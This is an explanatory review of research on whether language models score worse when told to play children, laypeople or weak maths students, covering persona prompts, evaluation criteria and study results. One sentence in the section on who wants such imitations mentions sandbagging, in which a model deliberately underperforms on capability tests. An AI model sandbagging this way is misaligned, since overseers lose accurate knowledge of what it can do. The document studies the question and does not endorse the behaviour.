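# Do language models really perform worse when told to imitate weaker agents?

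## What is a model asked to do when told to act less capable, and what would count as success?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people often instruct them to write as someone else, such as a travel agent, a historian or a character in a story. Sometimes the model is asked to imitate a weaker agent, meaning a person or system that would do the task worse than the model does. For example, a test designer may want the answers of a ten-year-old, a teacher may want the working of a student who is failing algebra, and a researcher may want the moves of a less capable program. A persona prompt is the instruction or text that tells or shows the model whom to answer as.

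A model told to imitate a weaker agent might drop towards that agent's accuracy and make the errors it would make, or it might adopt the agent's voice and still answer correctly. Researchers disagree about which happens, partly because they hold the model to different standards. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) looked for a trend across simulated ages and concluded that models can fit their abilities to the child they play. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for a drop from the model's ordinary mathematics score and concluded that all the models they tried struggled to produce one reliably.

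### How a model continues text, and as whom

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The w's are tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the n tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program draws one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. When a setting called temperature is zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures let it pick less probable ones. Raising the temperature makes the answers more random, but it doesn't make them reflect a child's view of the problem. Milička and colleagues tried three temperatures and found no consistent effect on how well the simulated children did.

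In the first of two stages, developers train a network to predict a vast body of text, mostly written by people, which produces a base model. This training rewards predicting likely text, whether or not it is true. If the text so far looks like a careless pupil's homework, the most likely continuation is more careless homework, so a model that filled in the right answers would be predicting badly. Shanahan and his co-authors describe this ability as carrying on "in the same vein". In principle, a good predictor should have no special difficulty imitating weaker agents, because its training text is full of people getting things wrong.

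The second stage complicates this. Developers show the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust it to make helpful, accurate replies more probable and inaccurate ones less so. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the helpful Assistant is itself one of the many characters the base model learned to produce, and that the second stage selects and refines it. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, then when a user tells a chatbot to play a struggling pupil, the Assistant character is playing the pupil. Milička and colleagues reported something similar when they had a model explain child psychology as an expert and then continue a child's conversation. They interpreted the result as an expert simulating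 a child.

One network can produce many characters because its training text includes novels, interviews, film scripts and forum arguments, and predicting the next line of an argument requires keeping track of who is speaking and what they want. Marks and his co-authors describe a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A sensible continuation depends on both people's aims. Shanahan and colleagues therefore distinguish the simulator, meaning the model together with the sampling procedure, from the characters it produces, which they call simulacra. The simulator's capacity is at least the sum of its characters' capacities, so a simulated six-year-old's failure to solve a puzzle is weak evidence that the model couldn't solve it.

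The characters are also less definite than an actor's part. Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object has not chosen one unless it wrote the object down somewhere. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well. Similarly, "a fifth-grader" could describe many possible children with different gaps in their knowledge, and each reply narrows the range. If an experimenter asks every question in a new conversation, only the prompt carries over from one answer to the next.

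### Three ways of specifying a weaker agent

The shortest way to ask a model to act less capable is to name a role. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) began their prompt with "You are simulating a 5th-grade student in Norway taking a reading comprehension test." The prompt then asked for the answer of a typical ten- or eleven-year-old and added that the student may not always answer correctly. It includes nothing about which questions such a child finds hard, or why, so the model has to supply that itself. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose that everyone who builds a simulated student should declare what the student knows, where the errors come from and how both change with teaching. A prompt that only names a role would fall at the lowest of their five levels, "unspecified".

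A second method leaves out the label and shows the model examples of the agent's behavior. In one of their conditions, Milička and colleagues opened the prompt with about a hundred lines of real conversation between a child and an adult, taken from CHILDES, a large archive of recorded child speech. The excerpt did not state the child's age, and the model had to continue as the same child in the test that followed. Language models are trained to continue text, so the method suits them, but a conversation about lunch shows how a child talks and may show very little about what she cannot work out. Samples of an agent's problem-solving show its limits more directly. Senthil Kumar's group included a condition in which the prompt contained one worked problem with faulty logic, hesitation and a wrong final answer.

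The most explicit method is to describe the errors or demand them. Senthil Kumar's group turned to it after one-sentence prompts failed. In early trials, models gave identical outputs whether they were told to simulate a student with above-average or below-average performance. The group then wrote a long description of a middle-school student who makes careless slips in addition, misreads questions, counts on his fingers, doubts himself and gets anxious. The prompt ended by telling the model to make realistic mistakes of those kinds, and the model also had to label each slip with a comment. In their example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The simulated student first adds 3 + 3 + 3 and gets 8, corrects it to 9, then adds five nines and gets 44 instead of 45.

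The more a prompt specifies the errors to make, the less the result shows about whether the model can work out for itself how a weak student goes wrong. Senthil Kumar and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether models obey an instruction to do badly, not to reproduce real students. A drop in accuracy under their prompt is therefore evidence for something different from a drop under the bare role prompt.

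### Who wants such imitations

Test designers need to know how hard a question is before they put it in an exam, and they usually find out through an expensive trial with real pupils. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead had models role-play classrooms of mixed ability, and compared the outcome with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the American programme of nationwide school tests. Builders of conversational systems use simulated users to test their products cheaply, but a simulated beginner who already knows everything won't show where real beginners get lost. Teacher trainers want simulated pupils for trainees to practise on, but Yuan and colleagues warn that trainees may learn to teach badly if the simulated pupil masters a difficult idea after one small hint.

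Safety researchers are interested in whether the choice of role might limit what a system can do. Milička and his co-authors infer from their results that a model prompted to simulate a human expert would not show superhuman ability, because it would also simulate human imperfections. A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities.

A loose imitation might be enough for some of these purposes, but researchers still need to check how loose it is, and often they haven't. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of studies of simulated learners from 2010 to 2019, mostly before the field used language models. Almost half of those studies offered no formal validation.

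### Five tests of a convincing fall

At a minimum, a model told to act less capable should score below its no-persona baseline, which is its accuracy on the same questions when it has no role to play. This doesn't always happen. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 95.2% of questions from the American medical licensing exam correctly with no role and 96.0% as a weak student. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini's score did fall, from 96.6% with no role to 93.9% as a weak student, but it also fell to 95.7% as a strong student. Playing any role can apparently move a score by about a point, so a drop of two or three points is weak evidence of imitation.

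The baseline also has to be high. Marks and colleagues point out that when a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know better. A model's wrong answer in a role is ambiguous in the same way. An error can count as the character's only if the model reliably gets the question right without the role. Senthil Kumar's group chose school mathematics problems that strong models already solved almost perfectly, so that the models could play high-performing students as well as weak ones. The high baseline also makes the strong models' errors in the weak role easier to interpret. The group scored the manner of the answers separately, because a reply can be full of hesitation and finger-counting and still end in the right number.

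Reaching the real agent's level is harder, and checking whether a model has done so takes data from real people. A simulated agent that answers more correctly than the real one would shows hyper-accuracy, which Balog and Bakken call superhuman bias. They had data for 2,359 Norwegian pupils. In the half of the classes they used as their target, pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. A model that dropped from 98% to 90% on that test would clearly be performing worse, but it would still be a poor imitation of these ten-year-olds.

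Matching the level is not enough either, because two test-takers can get the same total by missing different questions. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and real weak students get 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, for a mean score of 65. Three simulators, each of which scores 98 when it has no role, take the same test.

| | 50 easy questions | 50 hard questions | Total |
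|---|---|---|---|
| Real weak students | 90% (45 right) | 40% (20 right) | 65 |
| Flat simulator | 65% (32.5 right) | 65% (32.5 right) | 65 |
| Matching simulator | 90% (45 right) | 40% (20 right) | 65 |
| Shallow simulator | 99% (49.5 right) | 89% (44.5 right) | 94 |

The flat simulator matches real students' total score exactly, but it is useless to a test designer because it makes the two halves of the test look equally difficult. It misses 17.5 easy questions where real students miss 5, and it gets 12.5 more hard questions right than they do. A model would produce this pattern if it worked out every answer correctly and then changed about a third of them to wrong answers at random.

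Researchers check for this with item difficulty, the share of a population that answers a question correctly. They calculate it for each question in the real group and in the simulated one, then compute the correlation between the two lists. The matching simulator would get a perfect correlation here, but so would the shallow one, because it also does better on the easy half than on the hard half. The correlation does not reflect that the shallow simulator's total is 29 points too high. So passing a harder test does not guarantee passing the easier ones, and a study that reports only a correlation does not show whether the simulated group's overall score matches the real group's.

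A stricter test is whether the simulated students also choose the same wrong answers as real students. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) cites a discouraging result from a related task. When models wrote the wrong options for multiple-choice questions, the options were mathematically sound but missed real students' misconceptions.

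Classes with the same mean score can also differ in how scores are spread across individuals. The mean is 65 if every student scores 65, but also if half score 45 and half score 85. With a pass mark of 60, everyone passes in the first class and only half pass in the second. The split class can even have the same item difficulties as in the table. If the stronger half get all of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones right, they score 85. If the weaker half get 80% and 10% right, they score 45. The class as a whole then averages 90% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones.

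An experimenter can easily produce this failure by accident. Suppose they run the matching simulator a thousand times to get a thousand students, each with the same 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and 40% chance on a hard one, with all answers independent. The standard deviation of the total scores is then √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4 points, compared with 20 in the split class. Sampling noise alone does not make some students stronger than others, because that requires differences that persist from one question to the next.

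A simulated class will never match a real one exactly, so it helps to know how closely two real groups match each other. Balog and Bakken split their 80 school classes into two halves. The halves had mean scores of 68.7% and 66.1%, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their score distributions, which is zero when distributions are identical, was 0.006. That is about the closest match a simulator could be expected to achieve. *StudentSim* (2026) sets a stricter standard by training each simulator on one real learner's record and scoring it against that learner's held-out answers.

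Last, the result should hold when the wording or format of a question changes. A pupil who believes that the longer decimal is always the larger number will put 0.45 above 0.6 and 0.38 above 0.5, whether the question is multiple choice or a story about two jugs of water. She will still add whole numbers without trouble. Yuan and colleagues ask the same of a simulated student. The misconception should show up wherever it is relevant, and the mistakes should stay stable across questions with the same structure. Elsewhere, the student should perform at her usual level, without expert shortcuts or random noise.

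The persona prompt needs the same treatment as the questions. Balog and Bakken first used English instructions with Norwegian material, then repeated the test with instructions entirely in Norwegian and found that the language did not explain the high scores. Milička and colleagues caution that their confidence intervals hold only for the same model under identical conditions, since a slight change to a prompt can shift the outcome considerably. They add that any test of what a model can do also tests the examiner's skill in setting up the character. A single prompt is therefore weak evidence either way, because rewording the description of a poor student might lower the accuracy of a model that had stayed accurate or restore the accuracy of one that had dropped.

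## Does a model told to be a child or a non-expert perform like one?

Children are convenient weaker agents to imitate because psychologists have spent decades recording what they can do at each age. Milička and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now several generations old, as 1,296 simulated children aged one to six.

### Maxi and the chocolate

They used false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. In the first, a parent tells a story with puppets. Maxi puts his chocolate in the cupboard and goes to the playground. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Maxi comes back for his chocolate, and the parent asks where he will look. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi didn't see the move. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, where the chocolate is, but most children answer correctly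 by age four and a half. In the second task, the parent opens a candy box to reveal pencils, closes it again and asks what the child's twin sister will think is inside. The right answer is candy.

The model wrote all the child's replies as the conversation went along, and the Maxi script had seven of them. The plain prompt introduced the text as a conversation between a parent and a child of a given age. Of the other two prompts, one had the model first explain child psychology as an expert, and the other had it continue a real child's transcript.

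The 1,296 conversations are divided among many combinations of model, age and task. With the first two prompts there were 12 conversations for each combination, and with the transcripts there were 30. If half of 12 answers are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 79%. Samples of that size can reveal a trend across six ages, but they give only a rough estimate of accuracy at any one age.

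Human coders sorted the first reply to the final question into four groups: the correct answer, the typical wrong answer, no answer, and anything else. A second coder checked 30% of the replies and agreed with the first on 95% of them. The researchers then calculated accuracy from the first two groups only:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + typical wrong answers)

They left out the rest because a child who says "stickers" when asked about the candy box may not have followed the conversation. That is reasonable, but it can produce odd scores. If nine of twelve simulated one-year-olds babble and the other three say "cupboard", the group's accuracy is 100%.

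By this measure, the simulated children generally did better with age, and the six-year-olds did well. On the Maxi task, GPT-3.5-turbo improved gradually with age, although this pattern disappeared when it had to play the expert first. GPT-4 often answered the Maxi question correctly even as a one-year-old. Anna Marklová, one of the researchers, attributes such adult-like answers to the model's training as an assistant (Dolan, 2024, *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds*). But GPT-4 gave very few irrelevant replies except as a one-year-old, so the rule excluding such replies matters most at the age where its accuracy looks most surprising. Its score also can't be compared with that of real one-year-olds, who speak in single words and couldn't take the test.

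Milička and his co-authors single out the transcript prompt in their abstract as a condition in which GPT-4 was hyper-accurate, but in their results they call it the most effective way to simulate children of a particular age. Their conclusion suggests that GPT-3.5-turbo imitated children most faithfully with the transcripts and the plain prompt, while GPT-4 did so after the expert explanation. That difference would make both statements partly right. The article charts accuracy by age but gives no percentages in its text, and its data on real children come from earlier studies that did not use the same script. It is therefore better evidence that accuracy rose with the simulated child's age than that it matched real children's accuracy.

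In one of the conversations that followed an expert explanation, the simulated child answered "Cupboard!" and the model added in brackets that a child of about two doesn't understand that other people have different knowledge, and so would expect Maxi to "look for the chocolate where it was last left, i.e., the cupboard". This reasoning is muddled, because a two-year-old who fails this test says the drawer. If the note reflects how the model chose the answer, the model was simulating a failure and gave the correct answer by mistake. But the note came after the answer, so it may only be a bad justification. Either way, the scoring rule counts the reply as a success, so some of the apparent hyper-accuracy could come from botched attempts to simulate failure.

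The experiment also lacked a no-persona baseline. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) tested versions of the same two models without a role. Each of its 40 tasks had eight scenarios, including some in which nobody held a false belief, and a model had to get all eight right. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in past studies. If a model gets each scenario right independently with probability p, it solves a task with probability p⁸, so these results would correspond to about 82% and 96% accuracy on single scenarios. Some of the mistakes GPT-3.5-turbo made as a child could therefore be ones it would also make without a role. But those mistakes would not become rarer just because the prompt gave an older age, so the upward trend is still evidence that the model adjusted to the role.

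### Two slot machines

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, had language models play a game called a two-armed bandit while imitating people of different ages. A model can't recall the answers to this game from psychology textbooks. The player chooses between two slot machines ten times and sees the payout after each choice. Each machine's payouts vary a little around its own average, which the player doesn't know. The averages usually differ by much more than this variation, so a good player tries both machines and then stays with the better one.

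The main model was Vicuna-13B, a small open model further trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The prompt listed the payouts so far and asked which machine the model would choose "if you were" a person of a given age. The researchers used six versions of that phrase to reduce the influence of wording, and ran 2,000 games for each version and age.

Vicuna earned less reward when it played younger characters. In a regression of reward on simulated age and number of turns played, the coefficient for age was 0.17 between the ages of two and twenty. It was 0.26 when the researchers repeated the game with Llama 2, a larger model with 70 billion parameters, and both coefficients were statistically significant (p < .001). Between twenty and sixty, age had no significant effect on Vicuna's reward, similar to how mental performance levels off in adults.

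To find out why the younger characters earned less, they modelled each choice as

P(choose machine 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂RU)

V is how much better machine 1 looks on the evidence so far, and RU is how much more uncertain its average is than the other machine's. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. A large β₁ means the player favors the machine that seems to pay more, and a large β₂ means it favors the machine it knows less about. As the simulated age rose from two to twenty, β₁ increased (slope 0.04) and β₂ decreased (slope −0.03). Real children also explore more than adults do, so the change with age is in the right direction.

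However, the resemblance is loose. The researchers didn't have children play the same games, and a real two-year-old couldn't read the list of payouts. A lower β₁ means that choices depend less on what the machines have paid, which would also happen if an odd prompt made the model's choices more erratic. The higher β₂ is more specific to children, but the change is small.

### Sounding young

In Milička's experiment, the complexity of the simulated children's language rose with age more consistently than their accuracy did. The researchers measured complexity by counting the letters in each reply and testing how far a compression program could shrink it, since simple, repetitive text compresses well. By both measures, the language grew more complex with age for both models and all three prompts, mostly between the ages of one and two. With the plain prompt, some simulated one-year-olds repeated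 syllables, as real ones do. Asked where Maxi would look, one replied "Cup-cup! Choco!" The reply sounds like a toddler's, but it names the right place, which a real toddler would not be expected to do.

Later models imitate children's speech well too. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024), GPT-4o and Llama 3 played children of different ages. Even without examples, their language broadly followed the trends in CHILDES, the archive of real child speech, although a few examples helped Llama 3. Measures like these don't test whether the simulated child can solve a puzzle that a real child can't.

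Style and ability are hard to separate when the task is to write a description. Salewski and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe each of 196 types of car in 45 words, and removed the car's name from the description. A separate program then matched photographs of the cars to the descriptions. It got about 4% right with descriptions by a simulated two-year-old and 54.9% with those by a simulated twenty-year-old. Random guessing would get about 0.5%. The two-year-old described a Hummer as a big car that "goes vroom vroom", while the twenty-year-old described it as a large, military-style SUV for off-road use. Across all the cars, the reading level of the descriptions rose from about third grade to tenth grade.

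This is a much larger drop than any in the bandit game, and it is a real loss of performance for someone who needs to identify a car. But the childish vocabulary is enough to explain it, since small children don't use the words that distinguish one SUV from another. The model might still answer a multiple-choice question about cars correctly in the same role. Multiple-choice questions are a better test of whether the role affects more than style, because answering with a letter takes the same vocabulary at any age.

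### Remembering how children do

Milička's group chose famous tasks because they needed to know how real children perform. They acknowledge that the models had probably seen such tasks in training, but the models had probably also seen the results. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a set of reasoning tests for small models, includes a table of classic experiments which reports that, on Maxi-type stories, children under about four tend to go by reality and older preschoolers succeed. A model that has memorized this can produce the right trend without working out what a three-year-old would make of the story. The expert prompt even had the model go over the facts just beforehand.

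Some prompts directly state the expected result. One prompt in *CogLM* (2024) tells the model to imagine being a child aged two to seven who can't use symbols to represent things, which, taken literally, would rule out writing an answer.

A small change to the story could help show whether a model is imitating how a three-year-old thinks or recalling that three-year-olds fail the test. Suppose Maxi's mother phones the playground and tells him that the chocolate is in the drawer. A three-year-old who answers with the chocolate's real location is now right, but a model that had only learned that three-year-olds fail might make the child say the cupboard. Models can also get altered stories wrong when they aren't playing anyone. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes such mistakes on stories changed so that they no longer contain a false belief. Later work traced many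 of the mistakes to a poor grasp of the situation, and spelling out what the change implied fixed many of them. A test that uses an altered story would therefore also need a no-persona baseline.

Another option is to test an ability whose relation to age is less well known. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) includes a small pilot of this kind, with adults instead of children. Older people are worse than younger ones at telling AI-generated portraits from photographs. The researchers had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge 60 portraits as a typical person in their twenties or their sixties. Neither role changed any model's accuracy by more than 3.8 percentage points from its score with a neutral prompt. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% as a person in their twenties and 90.0% as one in their sixties, the reverse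 of the human pattern. The pilot used few pictures, but its result is what one would expect if models need to know how an ability changes with age before they can imitate that change.

### An intelligence test for newer models

*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the early experiments with children. The researchers built ten web-based tests modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard IQ test, and had models take them as children of 7, 10, 13 and 16. In one condition, the prompt gave only the age. In the other, the system included detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning for each age group, which the researchers based on recordings and writings of real children. The table shows the share of available points two of the models earned.

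| Model and instructions | Age 7 | Age 10 | Age 13 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, age only | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, detailed limits | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, age only | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed limits | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When told only what age to be, GPT-5.4 did slightly better as a seven-year-old than as a sixteen-year-old. It scored perfectly at every age on digit span, which involves repeating lists of digits from memory. Its memory score as a seven-year-old was 180, on a scale where the average child of any age gets 100.

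GPT-5.4 looks like a plausible child if you consider only its total of around half the points, but that total combines tasks it did far too well for a child with tasks it did very badly. On a test of arranging blocks to match a pattern, it earned between 9% and 15% of the points at every age it was told to imitate. It apparently couldn't do this task well in any role, so its low score there isn't evidence about imitation.

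With the detailed limits, scores rose with age or held steady in all four proprietary models that Shen and colleagues tested. The two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed little. Most of GPT-5.4's improvement in fit was verbal: its vocabulary score as the youngest child fell from 0.93 to 0.47, while its digit span stayed perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's digit span did fall, from 1.00 to 0.47 for the youngest group. But the limits included a filter that could withhold information from earlier pages or add noise to it. Withholding the digits a model has to repeat is closer to damaging its memory than to having it imitate a child's. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models mostly take on a child's surface features and keep adult-level abilities. This fits Balog and Bakken's finding that simulated ten-year-old readers scored far above real ones.

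### Laypeople and the wrong kind of expert

An adult expert can also be a weaker agent outside their field, like a historian taking a chemistry exam. Salewski's group tested this with Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they told each model to answer as the matching expert, as experts in related subjects and as experts in unrelated ones. On average, accuracy fell in that order for both models and in all four broad fields. The pattern broke down in subjects where Vicuna was close to guessing, as one would expect, since a model that doesn't know the answers can't do much worse by imitating a non-expert.

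Salewski and colleagues also included four neutral characters, such as "person" and "average student". ChatGPT did about as well in these roles as it did as an expert in a related subject, which suggests that the unrelated experts were somewhat below its usual level. But the neutral roles are still personas, and Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, criticise the study for having no condition without one. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert prompts of every length lowered MMLU accuracy compared with no role. Salewski's matching experts may therefore have done best only because those roles impaired ChatGPT the least.

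Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran a broader test with nine open models and 27 sets of questions. Their characters included people with six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, and they checked whether accuracy followed the same order. Education made a difference in some cases, but its effects were often inconsistent or negligible. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Salewski's group also saw accuracy drop when they added a race or gender to their expert characters. Because irrelevant details can lower accuracy too, a drop under "uneducated" is hard to attribute to imitation.

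*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of models playing ignorant characters on difficult questions. Six models from 2024 and 2025 were told to be a layperson with no training in the subject, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. One of the two benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%. Each model answered every question 25 times in each role.

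On this test, OpenAI's o4-mini did worse than its no-persona baseline in all three roles, and GPT-4o did worse as the toddler. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by 9.8 points as the young child, which the researchers attribute to a quirk of the model. On the second test, a mixture of engineering, law and chemistry questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse as the toddler and the layperson. Basil and colleagues conclude that such roles consistently lower accuracy, and more so the more ignorance they imply, but their results are less consistent than that. They also tested only for a drop from the baseline, whereas a model faithfully imitating a toddler would have to guess, and would get about 10% on the second test, where each question had ten options.

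When told to answer as an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused an average of more than 10 of the 25 attempts at each question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. If a grader marks those refusals as wrong, accuracy falls even if the model makes none of the mistakes a real economist would make in a physics exam.

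## Does accuracy fall when a model is told to be bad at mathematics?

School mathematics avoids some of the difficulties with simulated children and laypeople. A numerical answer is right or wrong whatever vocabulary surrounds it, and a guess is rarely right when there are no options to choose from. Senthil Kumar and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, and asked seven models each question three times. All seven were 2024 versions, which newer models have since replaced.

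### Seven models in the role of a weak student

The researchers tested each model without a persona, then with their long description of a struggling middle-school student, which asks for realistic mistakes. In another condition, they added a worked example in which such a student calculates how many of 500 lychees remain after half are sold and three fifths of the rest are eaten, and gets 85 instead of 100. They also tried self-revision, in which the model answered using the description without the example, judged whether its answer suited the student's level, and rewrote it. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

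| Model | No persona | Description only | With a worked example | After self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

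With the description alone, four of the seven models lost more than 12 points. The researchers write in their introduction that most models dropped by less than 5%, but in their table only GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and o1 did. Their broader claim that all the models struggled with the task is easier to defend if it means that none of them did it reliably. Claude's score, for example, fell by 6 points or by 72, depending on the prompt.

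The drops are too large to be a side effect of playing a role. The researchers also had every model play a strong student, using a description of similar length, and those scores stayed within 5.6 points of the baseline. Claude got 97.7% as the strong student and 74.0% as the weak one. One-sentence prompts changed nothing in the early trials, so the drops seem to depend on a description that spells out the mistakes.

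Adding a worked example that ends in a wrong answer made Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B more accurate than they had been with the description alone, while Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo became less accurate. The researchers suggest that including any example, right or wrong, may make it harder for a model to underperform. They used only one example of a weak student in this condition, so the effect could also be specific to that example.

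Self-revision had the largest effect, at least on Claude and the larger Llama. In this step the model checks whether a struggling student would have written its answer, so a correct answer is an obvious thing to change. Claude's score fell from 74% to 27%, which means at least 47 of every 100 answers must have changed from right to wrong. GPT-4o's score fell by only another 5 points.

The paper is inconsistent about which prompt produced these figures. An appendix on statistical uncertainty gives Claude an interval of 22% to 32% with the description alone and 89% to 95% after self-revision. But in the main table, those numbers fit the self-revision and worked-example columns. The intervals for the larger Llama are shifted in the same way. The researchers describe Claude's fall to 27% as an effect of self-revision, so the appendix labels are probably wrong. If the main table were wrong instead,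 self-revision would have restored Claude's accuracy.

This experiment cannot show whether 74% or 27% is the better imitation, because no students took the 100 questions. Real low performers may get many easy word problems right, in which case Claude made too many mistakes. The description also mostly concerns slips, such as adding wrongly or missing a piece of information. A student who has never understood percentages makes different errors, and a model can insert slips into a correct method without imitating that lack of understanding.

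### Nervous and correct

Senthil Kumar and colleagues devised a score called Degree of Contrast to measure changes that accuracy misses. GPT-4o reads the answers a model gives to the same question when playing the strong student and the weak one, and rates how much they differ on a scale from 1 to 3. A 1 means the two answers follow nearly identical steps. A 2 means the weak student hesitates or double-checks without getting badly confused. A 3 means the weak student struggles convincingly, with repeated mistakes or serious confusion, while the strong student's answer is flawless. Three people also rated 60 pairs of answers, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.77. That is good enough to compare models, though individual ratings may still be wrong.

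The average scores with the description alone ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4-turbo to 2.9 for Claude and the smaller Llama. o1 got 2.7, the same as the larger Llama, although its accuracy hadn't changed. In one problem, Julie has $500 and spends 20% of it on clothes, then 25% of what remains on CDs. As the weak student, o1 writes that it is scared of mental arithmetic, finds 20% by adding two lots of 10%, checks a subtraction twice and gets the correct answer of $300. In the same role, Claude first calculates 25% of $400 as $50, corrects this to $100, then subtracts the $50 anyway and gets $350.

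Both students sound unsure, but only Claude's would lose marks. The o1 answer contains no mistake, so it seems to deserve a 2 under the rubric. Yet o1's average of 2.7 means that at least about 70% of its pairs got a 3. Either most of its answers were more muddled than this one, or the judge too readily gave a 3 to answers that sounded nervous.

The labels that models had to put on their slips are no better a measure of error. In o1's answers, 36.6% of the labels were for careless errors and misreadings, compared with 25.8% in Claude's. But in the problem about Julie, o1 attached this label to a division and a subtraction that it had done correctly. Counting such labels shows only how often a model claimed to be struggling.

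The researchers noticed that models, especially o1, often made a mistake while playing the role and then corrected it before the final answer. They suspect that the models follow the instruction to make a mistake, but then fix it because they were trained to catch and repair errors. o1 reasons privately before it replies, so it may instead have already settled on the answer and added the hesitation when writing its reply. The visible replies aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

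o1's perfect record isn't clearly disobedience either. The model was told to make realistic mistakes and show confusion, but not to get the final number wrong. A student who makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it would satisfy those instructions. Senthil Kumar and colleagues accept that a correct answer doesn't by itself mean the model ignored the role. A teacher who wants to practise with a simulated nervous pupil might be content with o1's performance, while a test designer who needs wrong answers would get almost none.

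### How easily the mistakes disappear

In a further experiment, the researchers added a sentence about the student's race, based on official American definitions. The Hispanic student, for example, was a person of Cuban, Mexican, Puerto Rican or other Spanish culture or origin. These definitions have nothing to do with mathematics, but adding them undid much of the effect of the description on some models. Claude, playing the weak student, scored 74.0% when no race was specified and between 88.0% and 89.7% when one was. After self-revision, it scored 27.0% without a specified race and between 88.3% and 91.0% with one.

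The smaller Llama's score also rose, from 46.3% to about 60%. GPT-4o's rose by 2 to 6 points, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell by 3 to 7. The researchers see possible bias in the uneven changes between racial groups, but many of those differences are small. GPT-4o's score rose by 6.0 points when it played a white student and 2.7 when it played a black student, and with 300 answers each, that gap of about 3 points could easily be chance. The experiment also didn't test a neutral sentence of the same length, so the changes may be due to race, or any extra text may have made the model attend less to the request for mistakes.

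Most models answered more accurately as weak students when the descriptions of ability and race came after the question instead of before it. GPT-4o's score as a black student rose from 82.0% to 91.7%. The smaller Llama, however, made more mistakes in all three racial groups.

Another variation split the work into two stages. The model first answered as a weak student, with no race mentioned. A second prompt then told it to rewrite that solution in a style that reflected a racial background, without mentioning poor performance. GPT-4o's accuracy as a weak student rose from 79.3% in the ordinary condition to 91–92% after the rewrite, and Claude's rose from 74.0% to between 88.0% and 93.3%. Both models apparently corrected many of the errors during the rewrite, although a change of style should have left the mathematics alone. Errors made on request can therefore disappear at a later step if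 the prompt no longer asks for them.

### Asked outright to be wrong

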